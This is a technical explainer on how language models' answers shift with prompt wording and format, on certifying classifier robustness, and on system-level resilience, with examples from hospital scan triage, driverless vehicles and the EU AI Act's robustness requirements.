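A program can compute edit distance exactly, but edit distance ignores meaning. Whether one text paraphrases another depends on meaning, so a person or a model has to judge each case. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had one language model write paraphrases of test questions and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The same model then checked that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a second model checked that each version logically implied the other. People who reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. A few of the changed answers in such a study may therefore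 be correct because the paraphrase changed the question's meaning.

### Three measures, with five prompt formats

Suppose a model answers the same ten questions under five formats, A to E, where A is the original.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right | right | right | right |
| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
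| 8 | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 80% |

The spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest, here 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. It measures how much a benchmark score depends on the choice of format.

The rate at which answers change can be measured in several ways. One measure is the share of questions on which the model's result varies, which is 40% in the example (questions 6 to 9). Faghih and colleagues also compare the original result on each question with the majority result over all versions, and call the share of questions on which the two differ the mismatch rate. In the example, the majority result is wrong on question 7 and right on question 8, the reverse of format A, so the mismatch rate is 20%. These two differences cancel out in the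 accuracy, which is 70% for both the majority result and format A.

A third measure is the change in output probabilities. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9 under one format and 0.6 under another, its log probability falls by ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, although the answer stays the same. This measure detects shifts that accuracy misses, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) describes POSIX, a 2024 index, as measuring how likelihoods change when the prompt is perturbed.

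### Formatting in the models of 2023

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) introduced the spread as a measure in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar for generating prompt formats that differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering, and drew ten formats at random for each of 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks. Each prompt contained one or five solved examples, and every format used the same examples in the same order.

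Across LLaMA-2 and Falcon models, the median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for the LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. For GPT-3.5, the team searched 320 formats and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Testing more formats cannot lower a spread, so figures from ten random formats are lower limits.

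The choice of format could also decide which model looked better. Sclar and colleagues compared the 13-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. When one version led by at least 2 points under one format, the other led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. They therefore advised researchers to report the range of accuracy across plausible formats.

### Newer models

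Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, repeated the exercise with two commercial models of 2025 and several open ones. They used four groups of changes: word-level edits such as typos and extra spaces, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases. For each group they recorded the accuracy lost under its most damaging change, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. A selection of their results, in percentage points:

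| Model | Word-level edits | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial models are about as sensitive as open ones. The table supports this for word-level edits, but the same padding lowered the small Llama model's score by over 21 points and the commercial models' scores by less than 2. GPT-5 might also do better with more reasoning, though letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering reduced its average loss under three word-level edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

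Paraphrasing questions can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its accuracy. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and on paraphrases of them. Average accuracy over the paraphrases usually stayed within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% by majority over the paraphrases, but its mismatch rate was 13.9% and its result varied on 29.7% of the questions. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent, but none was fully consistent.

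The share of questions a model answers correctly in every version resembles robust accuracy. In the five-format example, this share is 50%, while the average accuracy is 70%. Like robust accuracy measured by attacking an image classifier, this share is an upper bound, because an untested paraphrase might still produce an error.

Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question before answering it. This raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, but often because the models declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1's correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points, with almost no increase in wrong answers.

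Studies that divide up the variance of the results seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Romanou and colleagues measure how much of the variance in single right-or-wrong results arises within questions, between formats of the same question. A question that a model gets right under a share p of the formats contributes p(1 − p). In the five-format example, the average contribution is 0.08 and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so wording accounts for 38%. For MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, they put the share at over half. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 2.7% of the variance in its results on the same test to prompt wording, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% under four prompts.

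The two percentages measure different things. Messing analyses the uncertainty of the average score, in which changes on individual questions largely cancel out, and his prompts do not change the questions or the answer format. Romanou and colleagues put typos into the questions. Rewording can therefore change the answer to a particular question without changing a benchmark's overall score much.

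### The scoring objection

Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many studies compare the probabilities of the permitted options, such as the letters A to D, and count the most probable one as the model's choice, even if the model would write something else. Suppose the correct option is B, "Paris", and the model would almost certainly write "Paris". The letters then have very low probabilities, perhaps 0.001 for B and 0.002 for C, and the program records a wrong answer. A prompt that leads the model to answer with a letter would remove the error without changing the model's ability to answer the question.

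Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 differently worded templates and compared other scoring methods with a language model acting as judge. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and labelled the response as matching or not. For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with scoring by option probabilities and 0.5 with the judge. Using the judge also made the ranking of four open models much more consistent across templates. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's.

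The objection applies directly to Sclar and colleagues' main results, which come from ranking the answer options by probability. It is weaker against Faghih and colleagues, who graded written answers and still found many changes. Hua and colleagues' own check with human graders also weakens it. They took 50 questions from each of six benchmarks and tested each question with 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Better scoring removes much of the variation in average accuracy, but a user may still get a different answer after rewording a question.

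Language-model judges are also sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports that rephrasing a judge's instructions made its verdicts less consistent on every type of task tested, by more than differences between repeated runs could explain. Hua and colleagues got nearly the same scores with a second judge, but their judges only had to compare a response with a known answer. When Messing used three judges to rate the safety of responses, a task with no answer key, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating.

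### Wording and run-to-run randomness

A model may also give different answers to the same prompt. Most systems choose each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the system always takes the most probable token, which should make the output repeatable.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it always picks the highest-scoring token. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting 100 million and then adding 1 gives 1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can change the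 order in which it adds numbers. This changes the last digits of the tokens' scores, which is enough to swap the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may change too.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini gave different outputs to identical prompts about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and a small Llama model did so less than a tenth of the time. Different words may express the same answer, so these rates don't directly measure changes in correctness. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends measuring this variation separately by generating new answers to the same questions.

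To isolate the effect of wording, one can compare how often a model's answers agree across two equivalent prompts with how often they agree when the same prompt is sent twice. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this on an artificial logic task. GPT-5's answers agreed 93.7% of the time when the prompt was repeated and 85.7% when it was replaced with an equivalent version. So 6.3% of pairs would be expected to disagree even without rewording, compared with the 14.3% that disagreed with it. Across the six models tested, rewording reduced agreement by 6 to 11 points. The comparison is imperfect because the study repeated only the original prompts, and answers to the equivalent ones may vary more from run to run.

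Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so the share they attribute to wording includes some random variation between runs, and they describe it as an upper bound. Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding to exclude chance, but rounding may still have introduced some randomness.

### Why Lipschitz bounds carry over poorly

For an image classifier, dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant (the largest possible ratio of output change to input change) gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the predicted class. With text, both the distance between inputs and the Lipschitz constant cause difficulties.

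A language model replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Words that appear in similar sentences tend to have similar embeddings, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" often appear in similar sentences. Suppose the embedding of "good" is at distance 0.7 from that of "bad" and 0.9 from that of "excellent". A model with a safe radius of 0.8 around "good" must then give the same output for "bad" but not necessarily for "excellent". Most points within the radius do not correspond to any word. Inserting "please" at the start of a prompt also shifts every later token, so comparing the prompts position by position gives a large distance for a harmless edit.

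The constant is a problem because standard self-attention has no finite global one. Brau and colleagues trace this to the way the layer multiplies the embeddings of two tokens together to decide how much weight one gives the other. A stripped-down case shows how the slope grows. Let three tokens have the one-number embeddings t, a and −a, and set all the layer's internal weights to 1. The output for the first token is

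(t·e^(t²) + a·e^(ta) − a·e^(−ta)) / (e^(t²) + e^(ta) + e^(−ta)).

At t = 0 the slope with respect to t is (1 + 2a²)/3. This is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single constant bounds the slope for every input. A model with a limited vocabulary has embeddings of limited size, which allows a finite bound, but that bound may be too large to prove anything useful.

Some researchers replace the dot product in the attention layer with the negative squared distance between the two embeddings. This gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer replaces each part of the transformer with a Lipschitz version. Brau and colleagues consider such changes better suited to keeping training stable than to certifying robustness.

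In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) use a model's gradient to approximate its behavior near a prompt. They then derive an upper bound on how much the log probability of the next token can differ between two prompts with the same meaning. The bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, so it helps explain the problem, but it cannot be brought close to zero. Because it relies on a linear approximation, it also does not guarantee a limit for prompts that lie far apart.

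### Guarantees for word substitutions

Most certificates for text use lists of substitute words instead of a radius. Someone specifies which substitutes are safe for each word, and the proof covers every combination of them.

The method is easy to follow with a classifier that scores film reviews by adding up one number per word, where a positive total means a positive review. In "a good and funny film", "good" counts +1.2, "funny" +0.9 and the other words 0. The permitted substitutes are "fine" (+0.6) and "decent" (+0.5) for "good", and "amusing" (+0.7) for "funny". The lowest possible total is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, so all six versions stay positive. The method saves more work on longer reviews. A review of 200 words with five substitutes each has 6²⁰⁰ versions, or about 10¹⁵⁵, but finding the lowest total takes only 200 small comparisons, one per word.

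In a neural network, the effects of words don't simply add up. In 2019 Robin Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation and trained models to keep the resulting ranges narrow. Their models classified 75% of film reviews correctly when a search chose the most damaging word substitutions, compared with 8% for models trained in the ordinary way. In 2020 Mao Ye and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to text by replacing Gaussian noise with randomly chosen synonyms, which made it possible to certify larger models. According to Tamponi and colleagues, Emanuele La Malfa and colleagues calculate a maximal safe radius for a given text, within which word substitutions do not change the prediction.

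A certificate of robustness to a list of word substitutions does not cover a typo, a reordered sentence or a new prompt format. Its usefulness also depends on whether the listed words are interchangeable in context. "Decent" can replace "good" in a film review but not in "a good deal of money", and a model that has to treat the two words alike may lose accuracy.

These methods also certify classifiers with a few fixed labels. A chat model can express the same answer in many ways, so a guarantee that its answer won't change would first need a reliable way to tell when two answers mean the same thing.

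## From a robust model to a resilient system

A certificate of robustness to changes in pixels or words describes only the model. A hospital that uses a model to find urgent chest scans also depends on scanners, computer links and radiologists, and on what the staff do when the model starts to miss cases. Systems engineers judge the whole system by its resilience.

### Robustness as one part of resilience

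Brtis, Cureton and colleagues, in *System Resilience*, an entry in the SEBoK, define resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". Adversity is any condition that could reduce the capability a system delivers. It can come from inside the system or outside it, by accident or by intent, and nobody need have foreseen it. Engineers pursue resilience in three ways:

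- **Avoiding adversity** means reducing exposure to it. The hospital encrypts its scans in transit so that outsiders can't alter them.
- **Withstanding adversity** means resisting a loss of capability. The model still finds the urgent cases when the scans are noisy.
- **Recovering from adversity** means restoring lost capability. The hospital replaces a faulty scanner and works through the delayed scans.

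Some engineers use the word only for what a system does after adversity strikes, which would leave out the encryption.

An international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC 9837, appeared in 2026 and applies to any system that people create, physical or conceptual, including services (ISO/IEC, 2026). Its draft, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2024), has the same three objectives and lists 14 means of achieving them, including robustness. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) also counts robustness among the means.

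Robustness mainly serves the second objective. The draft defines withstanding as resisting degradation of capability under stress, which is almost what Brtis meant by robustness in 2016. A classifier's ε-robustness is narrower still, since it concerns only one component and one kind of stress, a small change to the input. The draft also notes that what a system must deliver can change under adversity. During a power cut, a hospital might accept slow reports on routine scans as long as the urgent ones arrive on time.

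Other authors distinguish robustness from resilience differently. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience*, Woods (2015) sorts the existing uses of "resilience" into four groups, one of which treats it as a synonym for robustness. In *Practical Applications of Woods’ Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg illustrates the four concepts with a power grid. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital.

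| Meaning of resilience | Power grid | Hospital with a model for urgent scans |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound: returning to the earlier state after damage | Crews who repair failed equipment | Staff restore a working version of the model |
| Robustness: continuing to work as intended | Power lines on composite poles | The model classifies noisy scans correctly |
| Graceful extensibility: stretching to meet surprises beyond the design limits | Backup generators | Doctors from other departments read scans that the model can't handle |
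| Sustained adaptability: staying able to change as conditions change | Microgrids that support new functions | The hospital keeps collecting new cases and retraining the model |

The four can conflict. Eisenberg points out that composite poles are more robust than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to restore the line. Adversarial training creates a similar conflict. With a ten-step search, training takes about 11 times as much computation, and a hospital that needs a replacement model quickly may not be able to wait.

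Machine-learning researchers often distinguish robustness from resilience differently than systems engineers do. Bayram and Ahmed (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production*, use robustness to mean maintaining performance on noisy, changing or adversarial data, and resilience to mean the recovery of the whole pipeline from failures such as broken hardware or software bugs. This distinction helps divide tasks between teams, but it leaves out recovery when the model itself gets worse. For example, a new type of scanner can make a model less accurate without any hardware breaking or program crashing, and the hospital still needs to recover the lost capability.

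### A deep, short loss against a shallow, lasting one

Suppose two systems meet the same adversity. System A loses 40% of its capability for 2 hours and then recovers at a steady rate over the next 4. System B loses 10% and never recovers. One way to compare them is to add up the capability each loses over time. A loses 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 capability-hours before it starts to recover and ½ × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8 during the recovery, or 1.6 in total. B loses 0.1 capability-hours every hour, so its total loss exceeds A's after 16 hours.

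Brtis and colleagues list many other measures, including the maximum depth of an outage, its length, and the ratio of recovered to lost performance. If they had to choose one, they would choose the expected availability of the required capability, which is the probability that the system delivers what its users need, averaged over the scenarios considered. For a single scenario whose course is known, this is the fraction of time the system performs at or above the required level.

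| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest loss | 40% | 10% |
| Capability-hours lost after 10 hours | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Capability-hours lost after 20 hours | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Share of the lost capability restored | All | None |
| Share of the first 20 hours at 80% capability or more | 80% | 100% |
| Share of the first 20 hours at 95% capability or more | 72.5% | 0% |

Users who need 80% should choose B, which never falls below that level, while those who need 95% should choose A. Another measure on the list takes the ratio of the capability provided to the minimum needed and averages it over time. With a minimum of 80% and a period of 20 hours, A scores 1.15 and B scores 1.13. A scores higher despite spending 4 hours below the minimum, because its surplus in the other 16 hours makes up for the shortfall. This average would be misleading for a service such as a hospital, which can't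 treat Monday's urgent patients with Tuesday's spare capacity.

### Where recovery comes from

A model with fixed weights behaves like system B. Apart from rounding, it computes the same scores whenever it receives the same input. If dirt on a detector adds streaks to every scan, the model will make the same errors on such scans next month as it makes today. A technician may restore its accuracy by cleaning the detector. Recovery has to come from the rest of the system, usually a monitor that detects the loss, a fallback that takes over, and people who find and repair the cause.

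A monitor needs something to compare the model's output with. This is easier in the hospital than in many settings, because radiologists eventually read every scan and the model only affects the order. Suppose the hospital sees 100 urgent scans a day and the model normally flags 95% of them. Staff count the urgent scans the model misses, and an alarm sounds if there are 13 or more in a day. At the normal detection rate, a false alarm occurs about once in two years. If the rate drops to 75%, the alarm will almost certainly sound on the first day. If it drops only to 90%, the daily count reaches 13 about one day in five, so the problem typically continues for several days before the alarm sounds. A lower threshold would detect the drop sooner but raise more false alarms.

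Counting errors also doesn't protect against a single adversarial example, because one altered scan adds only one error to the day's total, which isn't enough to set off the alarm. The system has to avoid or withstand such an attack.

The fallback needs enough capacity for days when the model abstains more than usual. Suppose a factory camera inspects 10,000 parts a day using a classifier that can abstain, like those of Leino and colleagues. If it abstains on 2% of the parts and a person checks each of those 200 in 2 minutes, the checks take less than 7 hours. If a dirty lens raises the abstention rate to 20%, the checks take about 67 hours, and one inspector can't keep up. The model still avoids guessing on those 2,000 parts, but most of them go unchecked.

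Where the work can wait, a simpler fallback is to stop. Brtis and colleagues use the term "neutral state" for a condition in which operators can safely do nothing while they decide what to do. A factory line has such a state, unlike an aircraft in flight. They also count people as a part of the system that can adapt to situations nobody planned for. Their example is the Apollo 11 landing, when flight controllers had seconds to judge whether computer alarms were a reason to abort.

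### Three classifiers that make the same mistakes

Engineers often protect a function by duplicating the part that performs it. Suppose three classifiers vote on a two-class task and each is wrong on 2% of the inputs. The vote is wrong when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, this happens with a probability of

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012,

or 0.12%, which is 17 times better than one classifier. If they are wrong on exactly the same inputs, the vote fails 2% of the time and the two extra classifiers add nothing. A small overlap is enough to remove most of the benefit. If 0.5% of the inputs mislead all three and the rest of their errors are independent, the vote fails about 0.57% of the time, nearly five times as often as in the independent case. Voting can even do harm. If errors always occur in pairs, with each of the three possible pairs wrong together on 1%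 of the inputs, every classifier is still wrong 2% of the time but the vote fails 3% of the time.

Adversarial examples make shared errors more likely, because an example computed for one model often misleads others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on the same handwritten digits, starting each from different random numbers, and combined their outputs. The combined output had an error rate of 87.9% when they computed perturbations of up to 0.25 per pixel against only one of the networks, and 91.1% when they computed them against all twelve.

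The attacker does not need a copy of any of the models. In 2016 Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, which they could query but not inspect. They trained a substitute model on the answers to 800 queries and computed adversarial examples for it. The Amazon classifier misclassified 96% of these examples and the Google classifier 89%.

Both experiments used images of digits and large perturbations. Inputs that fool one model don't always fool another, as Nakkiran's single-network examples and the 2025 attacks on production cars showed. A designer still can't assume that models will err independently under attack, because the attacker chooses the inputs and will prefer those that mislead several models.

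The linear classifier with 10,000 pixels shows that an attack transfers better when the two models' weights have the same sign on more of the pixels. An attacker can bring this classifier's score from 0.5 to the boundary by moving each pixel by 0.005 against the sign of its weight. Suppose a second classifier also gives the image a score of 0.5 and has weights of the same size, with the same signs as the first on 75% of the pixels. The same perturbation then lowers the second score by 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.25, half of what is needed to reach the boundary. If the signs agree on only 50% of the pixels, the effects cancel and the second score hardly moves.

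However, unrelated weights do not help much against an attacker who knows all the models. With three such classifiers, the attacker only has to fool two. The weights of those two have the same sign on half of the pixels, and moving these pixels by 0.01 lowers both scores by 0.01 × 5,000 × 0.01 = 0.5. Voting therefore only raises the smallest successful change per pixel from 0.005 to 0.01.

Certified radii can guarantee the result of a majority vote without assuming that the classifiers' errors are independent. If three classifiers agree on an image and have certified radii of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the same norm, the vote has a certified radius of 0.3, the middle value, because two of the three are certain to keep their answers up to that distance.

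Engineers call a failure that strikes several parts at once a common-mode failure. Brtis and colleagues' remedy is diversification, which means using different technologies, data sources or suppliers. Adding a radar to a camera is likely to help more than running a second network on the same images, because a sticker that changes how a sign looks barely changes its radar echo. But the radar can't read the sign, so it can only confirm that an object is there.

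### A vision module inside a control loop

Many models feed a controller, and their outputs then affect their own later inputs. Suppose a driverless vehicle steers by camera. A vision module estimates how far the vehicle is from the centre of its lane, the controller steers accordingly, and the vehicle's new position changes the next image. Let e be the true deviation and u the deviation that outside influences such as crosswinds would cause on their own, each measured by its largest value over time. The vision module's estimate is at most 3 times the true deviation, so its worst-case gain is 3, and the rest of the loop has a gain of 0.25. (A perfect estimate would have a gain of 1.)

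The product of the gains is 0.75. Since this is below 1, the small-gain theorem guarantees that the deviation is at most u / (1 − 0.75) = 4u. A wind that on its own would push the vehicle 10 centimetres off course can move it at most 40 centimetres.

If a new version of the vision module has a gain of 5, the product is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer holds. The loop may still be stable, because steering normally opposes the deviation. The feedback amplifier was stable with a product of 100. But the engineers would need a more detailed analysis or new tests to show that the loop is stable. The new version could be more accurate on average than the old one, so comparing test accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

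A certificate for the model can enter this calculation directly. Suppose a perturbation of the image can shift the estimate by up to b metres, in addition to the factor of 3. Then

e ≤ u + 0.25 × (3e + b), which gives e ≤ 4u + b.

If the network's output changes by at most 0.4 metres per unit of ℓ2 distance between images, and the perturbation budget is 0.5, then b is 0.2 metres. If u is 0.1 metres, the vehicle stays within 0.6 metres of the centre under any perturbation within the budget, even if an attacker chooses a new one for every frame. Whether this is acceptable depends on the lane's width.

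The gain of 3 is harder to obtain than b because it covers the path from the vehicle's position to the estimate, which includes the camera, and ordinary movement changes images a great deal. If a black-and-white edge 100 pixels tall shifts sideways by one pixel, the image changes by 10 in ℓ2 norm. The bound of 0.4 metres per unit then allows the estimate to change by 4 metres, although the vehicle may have moved by only a centimetre. Multiplying the camera's gain by the network's Lipschitz constant would therefore give a bound too large to be useful. Engineers have to bound the gain of the camera and network together, over the images that the vehicle's movements can actually produce.

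### From missed frames to missed signs

A detector's error rate on single images can be a poor predictor of how a complete driving system behaves on the road. In 2023 Ningfei Wang and colleagues ran well-known attacks on stop-sign detection through a full driving system in simulation, and none made the vehicle run the sign. The researchers who designed those attacks had measured only how often the detector failed, and had not considered the vehicle's motion or the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. When Wang's team designed an attack that accounted for both, the vehicle often ran the sign. Resistance to attacks designed for one component is therefore weak evidence that a system will resist attacks designed for the whole system.

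A 2025 study of production cars introduced measures of an attack's success that account for the systems' memory of signs. As a simplified example, suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, and the sign is in view for 60 frames. If the failures were independent, the car would miss the sign in all 60 frames only 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6% of the time, and a system that remembers a sign after one detection would stop the remaining 95.4% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since a sticker that works at one distance probably works a little closer too, so the true chance of missing the sign in every frame would be higher.

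Memory has the opposite effect on false detections. If the detector reports a sign that isn't there in 1% of frames, the chance of at least one false detection in 60 frames is 45%, and the system stores that sign too. Designers can require several detections before the system stores a sign, but while this reduces false signs, it makes real ones easier to hide. Changing the number of detections required changes which of the model's errors affect braking, but doesn't improve the model itself.

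### Where the AI Act joins the two notions

European law uses the vocabulary of both fields. The fourth paragraph of *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Systems that continue to learn in use must also limit the risk that their biased outputs shape their future inputs.

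The fifth paragraph, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be resilient against attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. This includes, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that use adversarial examples.

The Act thus treats redundancy as a means to robustness, whereas engineers treat both as means to resilience. It also places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, although machine-learning researchers study them as the standard test of robustness. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions of performance. The cause of a disruption still matters to a provider who relies on redundancy, because three similar networks may satisfy the fourth paragraph when a processor fails but give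 almost no protection against the attacks covered by the fifth.

A provider can use the words "where appropriate" to argue that adversarial examples are not a relevant threat. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) works through such an argument for the track detector of a driverless train. It divides the concern "lack of robustness" into two goals. The first is to show that robustness against attacks is not relevant to this use, with an argument that a team of experts in safety, AI and railways has to approve. The second is to show that the detector is robust enough under the adverse conditions in its operational design domain, the written description of the conditions in which the train may run. The second goal is testable because the conditions are named. The first depends on a judgement about attackers, which someone should review when the train's surroundings or the available attacks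 change.

Providers have gained time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules now apply in two stages:

- From 2 December 2027 they apply to the uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education and migration as examples. The original date was 2 August 2026.
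- From 2 August 2028 they apply to AI in products that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial commentary, the European Commission has to write the high-risk requirements into the separate machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028.

### The missing standards

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, its system is presumed to comply. Tamponi and colleagues argue that the standards on robustness are too general to serve this role. In a report, the European Commission's research centre asks for a small number of requirements that apply to all sectors but are prescriptive enough to guide particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible, and point out that the formal request to the standards bodies is instead for a range of technical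 options, with guidance on choosing among them for a system's purpose.

Their best evidence is a comparison of two studies. Both used convolutional networks to detect disease in medical images and measured how well the networks separated diseased from healthy cases. One team worked with tissue slides of kidney cancer and tested its network against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other trained on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested on American ones. Neither team could have answered its question with the other's test. Two studies can't show how many standards are necessary, but they show that "medical image classification" is too broad a category for one test.

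Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping the general standards for terms and principles and adding a layer for each domain. Each layer would list the perturbations that matter in that domain, their causes and possible remedies. A public repository would collect tests and benchmarks and let providers add their experience between revisions. The plan depends on providers sharing what went wrong with their products, and they may have commercial reasons not to.

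European work on standards is unfinished, so a provider can't yet rely on a settled text about robustness. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible European committee has published 18 standards and has 35 under development. DIN, the German standards body, lists a 2026 draft on accuracy and robustness in its *AI trustworthiness framework*, but the draft's abstract describes a document about transparency. In StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, accuracy is now a separate part of the series.

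The international draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 on statistical methods, dated December 2025, came out shortly after the paper in which Tamponi and colleagues had called it promising but doubted that it would be specific enough. The draft requires a developer to identify the perturbations a neural network is likely to encounter and to set and justify thresholds for its performance under them. It distinguishes unusual conditions within the intended domain from inputs outside it. For a system built to recognise the German of Germany, background noise is an unusual condition within the domain, while Austrian German is outside it. Tests have to cover the perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. Control loops need combined tests too, since some tolerate a change in gain or a delay but not both.

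The draft also covers networks in use. A developer who moves a network to hardware with less precise arithmetic has to check that it still meets its thresholds. During operation, staff regularly collect new data and repeat the assessment against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. This would detect a lasting loss like system B's, but restoring the lost capability is outside the draft's scope. The draft also does not supply thresholds for any domain, so it answers only part of the criticism. It covers only neural networks, and its wording could still change because it is a draft for comment.

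### One requirement for model and system

Brtis and colleagues offer a sentence pattern for resilience requirements. It has places for the system, the adversity, the stress it causes, the capability at risk, the period, and the target with its measure. The four parts of a robustness claim (target, modifier, domain and tolerance) fit into the same pattern, so one text can cover both levels. Here is a specimen for the hospital's system, with invented figures:

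> Throughout its first two years of normal operation at hospitals A to D, the system for finding urgent chest scans shall meet these conditions despite image noise, equipment faults or deliberate alteration of scans:
>
> 1. **Small perturbations.** On 2,000 reference scans, the model has a certified accuracy of at least 70% for changes of up to 0.002 per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.
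> 2. **New scanners and patients.** The model flags at least 93% of 500 recent urgent scans from each hospital.
> 3. **Withstanding faults.** With any one scanner or server out of service, a radiologist opens at least 90% of urgent scans within 60 minutes.
> 4. **Detection.** If the model misses more than 12% of urgent scans in a day, the system raises an alarm by the end of that day.
> 5. **Recovery.** Within 15 minutes of an alarm, additional radiologists start reading all scans in order of arrival. Within 14 days, the supplier provides a model that meets conditions 1 and 2.
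> 6. **Overall result.** During at least 98% of the hours in each quarter, a radiologist opens at least 90% of urgent scans within 60 minutes.

Conditions 1 and 2 concern the model, and the rest concern the system. Meeting the first two doesn't guarantee the sixth, since a reliable model can't help a patient whose scan is stuck on a broken server. A system with a fragile model could also meet the sixth if it had enough radiologists, but the hospital would then be paying for a model that contributed little.

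The hospital can fall short of the 90% target for 2% of a quarter, or about 44 hours, so any delay in the alarm has to fit within that limit. If the model suddenly starts to miss 25% of the urgent scans, condition 4 allows nearly a day to pass before the alarm, and the hospital may fall short of the target during that time. The limit allows one such day in a quarter but not two. If the hospital had to meet the target 99% of the time, the limit would be only 22 hours. A single late alarm could then exceed it, so the hospital would have to check the model more than once a day.

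Condition 1 may be the hardest to meet. A change of 0.002 is only half a brightness level, but a medical scan has far more pixels than the small photographs on which verifiers have had most of their success. If no supplier can provide the certificates, the hospital could instead accept attacks by an independent team as evidence. It would then have to rewrite the condition, because a failed attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy and the condition requires a lower limit.
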